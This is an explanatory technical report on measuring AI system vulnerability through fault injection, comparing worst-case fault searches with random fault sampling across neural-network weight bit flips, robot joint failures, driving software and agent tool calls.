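# Worst-case fault search and random fault testing as measures of how vulnerable an AI model is

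## What are fault configurations and fault budgets?

Fault injection means testing a computer system by deliberately breaking one part and measuring the effect on the whole system. In an AI system, the broken part may be a number in a neural network's memory, a motor in a robot's leg, a distance estimate in a self-driving car's software, or an outside service that a language model calls during a task.

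Testers choose what to break in two main ways. In random fault testing, they draw faults from a probability distribution and summarise the harm, usually by its average. In a worst-case fault search, they set a limit, such as at most two failed sensors or one flipped bit, and look for the most harmful combination of faults within it. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same system. Comparing them requires separate terms for what breaks, the rules about what may break, and the harm that follows.

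### From fault to damage

Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never lead to failures, because the system overwrites the bad value before using it or a redundant part compensates for it.

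Work on AI systems often uses the word "fault" more loosely. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) uses it for both the original defect and the wrong value it produces. This report adopts that usage because it is convenient. A **fault** here is a defined departure of one component from correct operation, whatever the cause.

A **fault model** specifies which faults the tester considers and what each one does to the system. A **fault configuration**, written c, is a particular set of faults present together, with the place, value and time of each. A **fault budget** is a limit on the faults in a configuration. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks*, use the term for the greatest number of faults that can occur during one run of a program. A budget can also limit the size of each fault.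 On an analog chip, which stores each weight as a physical quantity such as a conductance, the budget might let every weight drift by up to 2 percent.

The **fault space** is the set of all configurations that the fault model and the budget allow. When the budget limits the number of faults, C(k) is the set of configurations with at most k faults. C(0) contains only the fault-free configuration, C(1) adds all configurations with one fault, and C(2) adds all those with two, so the space grows quickly with k.

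**Damage**, written D(c), is the loss that configuration c causes on a stated metric and test set, compared with the fault-free system. If the metric is accuracy, then

D(c) = accuracy without faults − accuracy with configuration c present.

The **worst-case damage** for a budget of k faults is the largest D(c) of any c in C(k).

Papers differ in how they calculate damage. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, divide the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent counts as 25 percent damage rather than 20 percentage points. Damage can also be slightly negative. When Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected bit flips into language models in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, one model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 82.82 to 82.87 percent. They attribute such small changes to noise in extracting the model's answers.

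### The same terms in four systems

| | Stored weights | Robot joints | Driving software | Tool calls of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | One bit flips | One leg joint loses all torque | One module output takes a wrong value | One call gets no reply |
| Fault model | Any bit of any weight may flip and stays flipped | Any of 12 joints may go limp for a whole trial | Any listed output may jump to its minimum or maximum for one camera frame | Any call may time out or return an error |
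| Configuration | Top exponent bit of one particular weight | Front-left calf joint | Brake command at 0 in frame 310 | Time-out on the third call |
| Budget | One bit | One joint | One output in one frame | One fault per task |
| Fault space | The intact model and every single flip | 13 configurations, counting the healthy robot | The fault-free drive and every choice of output, value and frame | The fault-free task and every choice of call and fault type |
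| Damage | Drop in accuracy | Drop in the share of trials without a fall | Lost safety margin in metres | Drop in task score |

The fault model must specify how long a fault lasts as well as what it does. Huang and colleagues flip one bit per trial, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. A flip in a weight corrupts every later step of the answer, whereas a flip in an intermediate result corrupts one pass through the network. On a code-writing benchmark, the three models they tested averaged 42.43 percent without faults. With flips injected while the models read the prompt, the average was 40.18 percent for intermediate results and 38.23 percent for weights.

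For robots, *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes the two joint faults that researchers study most. A locked joint can barely move or cannot move at all. A joint that has lost power is weak or, at the extreme, swings freely under load. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) weakened the 12 leg joints of a simulated four-legged robot one at a time. Under their controller, the robot stayed upright in 67.2 percent of trials when the front-left calf joint lost all its torque, and in 89.8 percent when the rear-right hip joint did. Both configurations use the same fault budget of one joint and differ only in which joint fails.

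Zhong and colleagues leave simultaneous joint failures for later work. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes one simultaneous failure, the loss of both hind legs, alongside the healthy robot and two single-leg failures. With whole legs as the components, C(2) has 11 configurations: one healthy, four with a single failed leg and six with a failed pair. The paper cites the robot's symmetry as a reason to test only four. Symmetry makes some configurations equivalent, but losing both hind legs is not equivalent to losing a diagonal pair, so the four tested conditions are a sample of the fault space.

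In driving software, when a fault occurs can matter as much as where. Jha and colleagues specify each injected fault by the variable it corrupts, the time it occurs and the false value it inserts. Their list of 98,400 candidate faults includes setting a brake command to 0 or 1, doubling or halving a speed, and making an obstacle disappear. They measure safety as the distance the car can travel without a collision minus the distance it needs to stop, so the same fault is more dangerous when this margin is already small. In one of their examples, another car cuts in on a highway and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the margin falls below zero.

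An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling external programs, or tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and specifies each fault by what fails, how long the fault lasts and where it applies. A fault can put altered characters, wrong words or the wrong type of data in a tool's reply, replace the reply with an error message, delay it or stop it from arriving.

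*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses a budget of one fault, which fires once, on the first suitable call from the middle of the task onwards. The fault may never fire, because the agent decides which tools to call. Two of the four fault types required a call to a particular tool, and they fired in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials. The analysis rightly drops the trials in which nothing fired, since a run without the fault provides no information about D(c).

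A budget also needs a unit. Jha and colleagues count one output corrupted over 10 to 100 consecutive frames as 10 to 100 faults. In Iannillo and colleagues' program, a single permanent fault affects every later matching call. A budget of at most one fault would therefore allow a lasting breakdown by the second count, but only a momentary glitch by the first.

Some definitions also include a probability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, describes a fault by its probability of injection, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. Random testing needs this probability to draw faults, but a worst-case search doesn't use it, because a configuration is either in the fault space or not.

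### Why some bits matter more than others

Memory holds each weight of a neural network as a row of zeros and ones, and a bit flip turns one zero into a one or the reverse. How far the number moves depends on the bit's position. Most language models use floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base two. The format bfloat16, for example, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, the digits after the point. For ordinary values,

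value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent code − 127).

Hong and colleagues illustrate the effect with the number 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. In bfloat16 its sign bit is 0, its exponent code is 124 (01111100 in binary) and its mantissa bits are 0100000. Single flips give these results:

| Bit flipped | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.1572 | 0.001 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.21875 | 0.0625 |
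| Sign bit | −0.15625 | 0.3125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 | 0.15625 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 8.5 × 10^−21 | 0.15625 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 5.3 × 10^37 | about 5.3 × 10^37 |

A mantissa flip changes a number by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2^128, roughly 3.4 × 10^38.

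*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) ranks mantissa flips as causing the smallest expected change, followed by sign flips and then exponent flips. This ranking holds on average, but in the table two of the three exponent flips change the number less than the sign flip does, because one only doubles it and the other shrinks it almost to zero. The largest changes come from high exponent bits that flip from 0 to 1. The top exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all weights. The next few bits are usually 1 already, so flipping them makes the weight smaller.

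Measurements fit the arithmetic. In five small image classifiers, Hong and colleagues found that every flip that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value went from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in one model's intermediate results, using float16, a format with a shorter exponent. Without faults, the model answered 84.00 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. It scored 62.79 percent with the top exponent bit flipped and above 80 percent with any other bit flipped. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports the same pattern in training, where faults in exponent bits raised the model's loss or produced invalid numbers, while faults in sign and mantissa bits had no noticeable effect.

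The number format is therefore part of the fault model. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a single flip can change its value by at most half its range.

### Accidental faults and chosen faults

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish natural faults, which physical processes cause without human participation, from malicious faults, which someone introduces to do harm. Human mistakes belong to neither group. For measurement, the important difference is whether anyone selects the configuration. Wear, radiation and ordinary network trouble cause faults regardless of how much damage will result, but an adversary can choose the most damaging configuration within reach, however unlikely it would be to occur by accident.

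Budgets make sense in both cases, for different reasons. Accidental faults rarely occur together. If two components each fail independently in one run out of a thousand, both fail in the same run only once in a million. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating how often hardware faults disrupt a neural network, accordingly works with independent bit flips under a "single-fault assumption". This assumption is weaker when faults share a cause. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that produces errors in several components at once.

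Error-correcting memory can also change how many flips a fault budget should allow. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that it repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Huang and colleagues use one flip in most of their experiments, partly because not all graphics processors have full error correction. They also tried two flips in the same weight, and average accuracy over 13 benchmarks fell from 63.97 percent with one flip to 61.92 percent with two.

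When an adversary causes the faults, the budget describes what the adversary is able to do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues base theirs on the physical limits on how many faults anyone can cause in a single run. A limit is needed even without an adversary. If every sensor may fail and every weight may change, the worst case is total failure for every system, so it can't be used to distinguish a sturdy design from a fragile one.

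A worst-case search can be useful even when no adversary chooses the faults. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to survive the loss of any one of its twelve joints needs the result for the joint whose loss does the most harm.

### A system with six sensors

An invented system with six sensors, A to F, illustrates these definitions. The only possible fault is the complete loss of a sensor, and damage is the number of points the system loses on a 100-point test. A and B back each other up, so losing either one alone does no damage, but losing both does 60 points of damage. Losing any one of C, D, E and F does 2 points of damage, and these losses add up.

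With exactly two faults there are 15 possible pairs:

| Sensors lost | Number of pairs | Damage of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 60 |
| AC, AD, AE, AF, BC, BD, BE, BF | 8 | 2 |
| CD, CE, CF, DE, DF, EF | 6 | 4 |

In the notation above, D({A}) = 0, D({C}) = 2 and D({A, B}) = 60. The fault space C(1) has seven configurations (the intact system and six single losses), and its worst-case damage is 2. C(2) adds the 15 pairs, for a total of 22, and its worst-case damage is 60. An engineer who tested only single faults would rank A and B as the two least important sensors in the system.

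## When is a worst-case result an upper bound?

Let W(k) stand for the worst-case damage with a budget of k faults:

W(k) = max D(c), over all c in C(k).

For the six sensors, W(2) is 60 points, so losing up to two sensors can never cause more than 60 points of damage, however likely each loss is. W(2) is easy to find here because the example lists the damage for all 22 configurations. In most real systems, testers can measure only part of the fault space, and the largest damage they observe is not an upper bound on the damage from faults they didn't test.

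### Why the maximum bounds every average

The proof takes two lines. Let p(c) be the probability of configuration c under any distribution over C(k).

1. D(c) ≤ W(k) for every c in C(k), because W(k) is the largest of these values.
2. Average damage = Σ p(c) D(c) ≤ Σ p(c) W(k) = W(k), because the probabilities add up to 1.

If all 22 sensor configurations are equally likely, the average damage is 108/22, or about 4.9 points. If a shared power supply failure disables A and B together in half of all runs and nothing else ever fails, the average is 30. It reaches 60 only if A and B fail together in every run. No number below 60 therefore bounds the average under every distribution.

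The second line assumes that every fault configuration stays within the budget, and accidental faults don't respect budgets. Suppose each sensor fails independently in one run out of 100. Three or more then fail together in about one run out of 50,000. The test has only 100 points to lose, so these runs add at most 0.002 points to the average. In general,

average damage ≤ W(k) + (probability of more than k faults) × (greatest damage the metric allows).

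The correction is small here because the faults are independent, and it grows when they share a cause. W(k) does not bound the damage from a single run outside the budget. If A, B and C fail together and their losses add up, the damage is 62.

W(k) never falls as the budget k grows, because C(k) includes every configuration with fewer faults. It could fall if the budget required exactly k faults. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes image models in which flipping a second sign in the same filter can partly cancel the effect of the first flip.

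### Found, exact and proved values

An exhaustive search measures every configuration, so it returns W(k) itself. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) came close to this for hardware malware detectors, which are small on-chip classifiers that read a processor's activity counters and flag malicious programs. Each fault either fixed one of the detector's decisions at a constant value or flipped one bit of a stored parameter. The researchers tested every listed fault in 101 of the 140 detector designs that had any. In one decision tree, 3.9 percent of the 3,910 listed faults lowered recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, by at least 5 percentage points. The worst fault lowered recall from 97.0 to 36.9 percent.

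A complete list of faults also shows how much damage would still be possible after protecting some parts of the model. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate that protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would reduce the greatest loss of recall from 60.1 points to 3.3, if the protection works perfectly. If they had missed a more damaging fault in one of the other 99 parts, the 3.3 figure would be too low.

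Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested 27 more designs on random samples of faults, and 12 ran out of time. A random sample gives a margin of error for the percentage of faults that are harmful, but not for the damage the worst untested fault could do. They therefore warn that a zero in their results means only that they observed no critical fault.

Even an exhaustive search covers only the faults included in the fault model. Some of the detectors compare a program with stored training examples, and the researchers listed no faults in that memory. Four of these designs had no listed faults at all, so an exhaustive search would give them a worst-case damage of zero. That result would be correct for the fault model but wouldn't help anyone choose a detector. The researchers suspect that the most consequential faults they haven't measured are in this memory.

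When testers measure only some configurations, the largest damage they see is a **found maximum**. It comes from a configuration in C(k), so it can't exceed W(k). Further testing can raise it but never lower it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) discusses the corresponding mistake for altered inputs, which is to conclude that a model is robust because an attack failed to find a harmful input. One harmful case proves that a model is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe takes an argument about all cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) treats proving vulnerability and proving safety as separate problems for faults in stored weights.

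A **proved bound** is a value that the damage can't exceed. Gokavarapu and colleagues call a certificate sound if its value is always at least as large as the true maximum. One way to get such a value is to find the maximum over a larger set that contains every original case and is easier to analyse. This maximum can't be smaller than the original one, but it may come from a case that could never occur, which makes the bound higher than it needs to be.

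Together these give the chain

found maximum ≤ worst-case damage ≤ proved bound.

In the six-sensor example, a greedy search adds one fault at a time, always choosing the one that does the most further damage. It starts with C for 2 points, adds D for another 2 and stops at 4, without measuring A and B together. For a proved bound, suppose the design guarantees that losing any set of sensors does at most 35 points of damage for each of A and B in the set, and at most 5 for each of the others. Losing two sensors can then do at most 35 + 35 = 70 points of damage. The greedy result of 4 is far below the true worst case of 60, while the proved bound of 70 is above it.

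An engineer who doesn't know the true worst-case loss can still make some decisions using the found maximum and the proved bound. If the system is allowed to lose up to 80 points, the proved bound is enough to accept it. If it is allowed to lose only 3, the found maximum is enough to reject it. If the limit is 50, the engineer can't tell from these two numbers whether the system is acceptable.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, provide all three values for real networks, though for altered inputs instead of faults. Their networks classify images of handwritten digits, and the budget limits how far each pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed change. Each row below is a separately trained network with the same architecture:

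| Largest pixel change | Error without changes (%) | Found by a gradient search (%) | Exact worst case (%) | Earlier proved bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

After subtracting the error without changes, the last row gives damage of 13.1 points for the gradient search, 22.9 for the true worst case, and 36.4 for the proved bound. The search missed more than two fifths of the worst-case damage, and the bound overstated it by more than half. With the smallest budget, the search was only 0.27 points short, so a search that comes close on a small budget may fall well short on a larger one.

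Tjeng and colleagues could not find the exact worst-case error for another digit classifier. Their program reached its time limit on some images, so they could only place the error between 14.36 and 30.81 percent.

Their measure differs from D(c) in that they pick the worst change separately for each image, whereas a fault in a stored weight stays the same for the whole test set. Choosing the worst fault separately for each input gives a total at least as high as using one fault throughout, so a per-input worst case over the same fault space is an upper bound on W(k).

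Whether a worst-case result is an upper or a lower bound also depends on which quantity a paper reports. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which no allowed change succeeds. A search that finds successful attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and therefore a lower bound on the damage. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the last row of the table, robust accuracy is 51.02 percent, the search gives 60.78 and the earlier certificate gives 37.51. The survey *SoK* (2020) likewise describes attacks as overestimating and verification as underestimating the same quantity.

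### Two meanings of "upper bound on vulnerability"

So far, "upper bound" has meant that no allowed set of faults does more damage than W(k). People also use the phrase to compare attackers with different knowledge of the model. A tester who can read every weight should be able to do at least as much damage as an adversary who can't. If so, the tester's result is an upper bound on the damage any less informed adversary can do.

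A tester with full access can use any method open to someone who sees only the model's outputs, and others as well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which deals with altered inputs, describes attacks without access to the model's internals as a subset of full-access attacks, and states that full-access attacks should do better. But this compares the best method available to each side, and the particular methods a tester has run may be poor ones.

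With the six sensors, a tester might measure the exact loss from removing each one alone, pick the two most damaging, and report a loss of 4 points. Removing two sensors at random has a 1 in 15 chance of causing a loss of 60 points.

The same thing happens in real models. Galil and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which bits to flip in image classifiers with 8-bit weights. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that each model lost:

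| Model and budget | Gradient search with real images | Search with synthetic images | Ranking from the weights alone | Ranking after one pass on a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one flip | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 99.4 |
| ViT-B/16, five flips | 30.1 | 5.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 (with four flips) |

For ViT-B/16 with five flips, the gradient search used real images and repeated runs of the model, and it found damage of 30.1 percent. The ranking from the weights used no images and never ran the model, yet it found more than three times as much damage. The gradient search's result was therefore far below what an adversary with less information could do. The ranking is not reliably better, since it found only 6.6 percent on ResNet-50 with one flip.

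When a search finds nearly total damage, no further proof of an upper bound is needed, because a model can't lose more than 100 percent of its accuracy. For ViT-B/16 with five flips, the worst-case damage therefore lies between 99.3 and 100 percent. When a search finds little damage, the worst case could still be anywhere between that result and 100 percent.

Testers can catch some poor searches by running simpler methods alongside them. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, recommends a random search as a basic check. If it finds harmful inputs that the standard attacks missed, those attacks need improving. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats better results from the less informed method as a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points in a useful direction. It is then sensible to report the largest damage that any of the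 methods found, although another method may find more.

An exact W(k) or a proved bound covers any adversary confined to the fault space, however much the adversary knows, because it applies to every configuration in that space.

### Locking a robot arm's joints one at a time

When only one fault is allowed, an exhaustive search is often feasible. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movement commands for a robot. One of these models, π0.5, controlled a simulated arm with seven joints, numbered 0 to 6. They locked each joint in turn for the whole of a trial, running 40 tasks 50 times each, or 2,000 trials per joint. In a second experiment, they left the joints unlocked but raised the friction in one of them to as much as 300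 times its normal level.

Without faults, the model succeeded in 96.6 percent of trials. Damage in the table is the drop from that figure in percentage points:

| Faulty joint | Success when locked (%) | Damage | Success at 300 times normal friction (%) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 39.2 | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 96.6 | 34.0 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 59.1 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 91.5 | 5.9 | 90.7 |
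| 4 | 85.2 | 11.4 | 84.3 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 9.7 | 89.0 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 29.9 | 67.7 | 28.9 |
| Mean | 48.4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 41.5 |

For locked joints, the fault space has eight configurations, counting the healthy arm, and the study tested all of them. The worst-case damage is therefore 96.6 points, about twice the mean. Each success rate is an estimate, but with 2,000 independent trials its standard error is at most about 1.1 points, too small to change which joint is worst. (A second comparison in the paper gives joint 3 a success rate of 6.3 percent and the seven joints a mean of 48.6, which makes no difference here.)

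The mean depends on the assumption that every joint is equally likely to lock. If only joints 4 and 5 ever locked, and equally often, average success would be about 86 percent. If only joints 1 and 3 did, it would be under 3 percent. The worst-case result is an upper bound on the damage under either assumption.

A worst-case result doesn't carry over to a different robot. π0.5 was also run on a physical arm of another make, where it had to pick up a bowl and put it down. It failed every trial with joint 4 or joint 5 locked, although these were the two least harmful joints to lock in the simulation. The arm and the task had both changed, so D(c) had to be measured again. Only those two joints were tested because locking most of the others would have made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk.

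Joint 1 mainly controls vertical movement, and Jo and colleagues report that locking it makes many of the tasks physically impossible. Even the best possible policy would fail those tasks, so the worst-case result of zero for joint 1 partly measures the arm's physical limits rather than the model that controls it.

Ranking controllers by their worst joint can make them look equal and miss a real improvement on the other joints. With joint 1 locked, π0.5 scored zero, as did a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, and π0.5 with a correction method that knew exactly which joint had locked. The researchers' own correction module raised π0.5's mean success over the seven joints from 48.4 to 55.2 percent but left joint 1 at zero. That failure is weak evidence that the tasks are impossible, because the researchers had excluded joints 1 and 3 from the module's training.

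A fairer baseline for the policy would be the success rate of the best possible controller with the same joint locked. Damage measured from that baseline would exclude tasks that no controller could complete. The baseline is difficult to establish because it requires working out what is achievable for every task and every joint.

The friction faults are meant to avoid this problem. The arm can still reach every position under friction, so Jo and colleagues regard the tasks as still feasible and conclude that physical impossibility can't explain the whole drop in performance. The results for joint 1 support this conclusion. Its success rate was 64.3 percent at 150 times normal friction and 34.0 percent at 300 times, compared with zero when locked. The worst joint is now joint 3, at 5.9 percent.

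Joint 3 is less convincing. Its success rate under the heaviest friction is almost the same as when it is locked, and every joint except joint 1 is within 7 points of its locked result. The simulated motors kept their normal force limits, so this much friction may hold a joint nearly still. Even if the arm can reach a position, the motor may be too weak to get it there in time. A controller that completed the tasks under the same friction would show that the arm can still do them. Without that evidence, the worst-case result for friction may partly reflect the arm's physical limits as well as the model's vulnerability.

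A joint is either locked or not, but friction can take any value, and the study tried only 150, 200 and 300 times the normal level. With friction raised in one joint by up to 300 times, the largest drop in success it found was 90.7 points. That would be the worst case if more friction always did more damage. This is plausible, though success with joint 5 rose slightly, from 87.9 percent at 150 times normal friction to 89.0 percent at 300 times, a change small enough to be chance. Success was 96.6 percent at normal friction and can't fall below zero, so the worst-case drop is between 90.7 and 96.6 points.

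## Why does an average over random faults understate the danger?

If exactly two of the six sensors fail, the average damage over the 15 possible pairs is 100/15, or about 6.7 points. The worst pair, A and B, does 60 points of damage. An engineer who sees only the average has no reason to suspect that any pair could disable most of the system.

Let p be the share of configurations that are dangerous, b their average damage, and a the average damage of all the others. If every configuration is equally likely,

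average damage = (1 − p) × a + p × b.

For the sensor pairs, p is 1/15, a is about 2.9 and b is 60. The pair AB contributes 60/15 = 4 of the 6.7 points, a large share only because there are so few pairs. A system with 200 sensors has 19,900 pairs. If one of them does 60 points of damage, it adds only 60/19,900, or 0.003 points, to the average, but the worst case is still 60. Adding harmless components to the list of possible faults therefore lowers the average damage without making the system safer.

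The average does limit how common severe failures can be. If no fault improves the system, the share of configurations that do at least d points of damage can't exceed the average damage divided by d. With an average of 6.7, at most 11 percent of the pairs can do 60 points or more (the true share is one in 15). But this limit is little help to someone who needs to know whether any dangerous pairs exist.

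### How many random tests does it take to find the worst case?

Testers usually estimate the average from a sample, and the worst configuration may not be in it. Each random draw misses the dangerous configurations with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A tester who draws ten sensor pairs at random misses AB with probability (14/15)^10, or about 50 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding it takes 44 draws, almost three times the number of pairs, because random draws repeat. If each draw has a small probability p of finding a fault, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p draws, so a one-in-a-million fault takes about 3 million.

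The estimated average can look stable long before then. Ten draws that miss AB average about 2.9 points, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.6, well below the true average of 6.7. All ten results are 2 or 4, so the tester can't tell from their spread that the estimate is too low. If one of the ten draws happens to be AB, the average is about 8.6.

The same formula predicts the effect of several random faults together. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the values a graphics processor was working on while it ran six language models. One flip changed the output or crashed the program in 21.7 percent of runs, averaged over the models. If eight flips act independently, at least one should have one of these effects in 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or 85.9 percent, of runs. They measured 85.6 percent.

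### What do zero failures show?

Suppose a tester runs n random trials and none of them fails. The failure probability could still be above zero, but if it were too high, a clean record would be unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If n random trials produce no failure, the failure probability is, with 95 percent confidence, no more than about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that limit is 0.3 percent. In a fault space of a billion equally likely configurations, up to about 3 million could still be dangerous.

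The 3/n rule concerns only how often failures happen. On a test where a system can lose at most 100 points, a failure probability of 0.3 percent adds at most 0.3 points to the average damage. That bound is useful to someone operating many systems under random faults, but the worst-case damage could still be the full 100 points, and the thousand clean trials are no evidence against that.

### Choosing a sample size

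Statistical fault injection is a more careful form of random testing, in which the tester first decides how precise the answer must be and then calculates how many faults to inject. The usual target is a failure rate, meaning the share of faults that cause a failure. For a large fault space, the required sample is

n = z² × q(1 − q) / e²,

where q is the failure rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 2.58 for 99 percent confidence. Since q is unknown at the start, a cautious tester uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 1 percentage point then takes about 16,600 injections, and a margin of 5 points takes about 660.

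*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) tested this on a reconfigurable chip running a network whose weights have only two possible values. An exhaustive search of the chip's configuration memory would have taken 1.9 million fault injections. The researchers used a sample of about 194,000 injections as their reference and compared smaller samples with it. They concluded that a sample of about 16,000, sized for a 1-point margin of error, gave trustworthy results, but that a sample sized for a 5-point margin did not.

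The formula doesn't include the size of the fault space, apart from a correction for small spaces that barely matters here. This makes random sampling efficient for estimating failure rates but poor for finding the worst fault. A sample of 16,600 faults estimates the failure rate equally well in a space of 2 million or 200 million, but the chance that it includes the single worst fault is under 1 percent in the first and under 0.01 percent in the second.

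*TreeFI* reduces the sample further by using the fact that a flip's effect depends on the number it hits. For each layer and bit position, it divides the network's values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It gives each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the expected size of the change, and allocates injections in proportion to

W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is how often values in that range occur. It then measures the failure rate in each range and adds the rates together, weighted by W. A failure here means that the network's first-choice label for an image changes.

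The researchers checked the method on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough to test exhaustively for faults in its intermediate results. TreeFI's errors were within the 1-point target, and it identified the same bits and layers as the most vulnerable. It took 28 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for an earlier statistical method. The table shows how few injections it needs in larger models:

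| Model | Injections for an exhaustive test | Injections with TreeFI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 9,437,184 | 34,934 | 0.37 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 14,024,704 | 103,552 | 0.74 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 58,097,664 | 34,816 | 0.060 |
| DeiT-Small | 116,195,328 | 24,254 | 0.021 |
| DeiT-Base | 232,390,656 | 26,970 | 0.012 |

This is strong evidence that sampling can estimate failure rates and show which parts of a network fail most often, but it isn't evidence about the worst single fault. The allocation formula partly works against finding that fault, because the square root is largest at r = 0.5 and falls towards zero as r approaches 1. A range where nearly every flip is expected to do harm therefore gets fewer injections than an equally common range where the outcome is uncertain (about a fifth as many at r = 0.99 as at r = 0.5). This makes sense for estimating a rate, because a tester learns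 little from repeating an experiment with a predictable result, but someone looking for the worst fault would want to test that range more.

Testers can also draw the faults they expect to be harmful more often. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) used gradients to estimate each bit's influence on the output and sampled influential bits more heavily. This made the share of harmful faults in the sample up to 15 times as large as under uniform sampling, which cuts the number of draws needed to find one by about the same factor. A plain average over such a sample would overstate the damage from random faults unless the tester weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

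### Half the weights, but about 1 percent of the flips

How much this matters depends on how damage is distributed in real models. Hong and colleagues called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10 percent of its original value. In 18 of their 19 image classifiers, 40 to 51 percent of the weights were vulnerable. Every model also had at least one bit that, when flipped, removed more than 90 percent of the model's accuracy.

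These figures are consistent with studies in which most random flips do nothing, because a vulnerable weight usually has only one dangerous bit. Hong and colleagues tested every bit of their small baseline classifier for handwritten digits, which had 21,840 weights of 32 bits each, or 698,880 bits in total. They found 10,972 vulnerable weights and 11,019 dangerous flips, so half of the weights were vulnerable but only about 1.6 percent of the flips were dangerous.

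They made a similar estimate for VGG16, a much larger classifier with 138 million weights. Testing every bit would have taken about 942 days, so they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images. About 42.1 percent of those flips were dangerous. Each weight has 32 bits, so if no other bit matters, a random flip is dangerous with probability 42.1/32, or 1.32 percent. Even if each dangerous flip removed all of the model's accuracy, these flips would lower the average accuracy over random flips by only 1.32 percent.

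The vulnerable share is close to half because the damage depends on the weight's sign. Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight makes it enormous but leaves its sign unchanged. Most of these networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. An enormous negative weight usually produces a large negative value, which ReLU removes, while an enormous positive weight produces a large positive value that passes through and overwhelms the other values. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in the small digit classifier rose from 50 to 99 percent.

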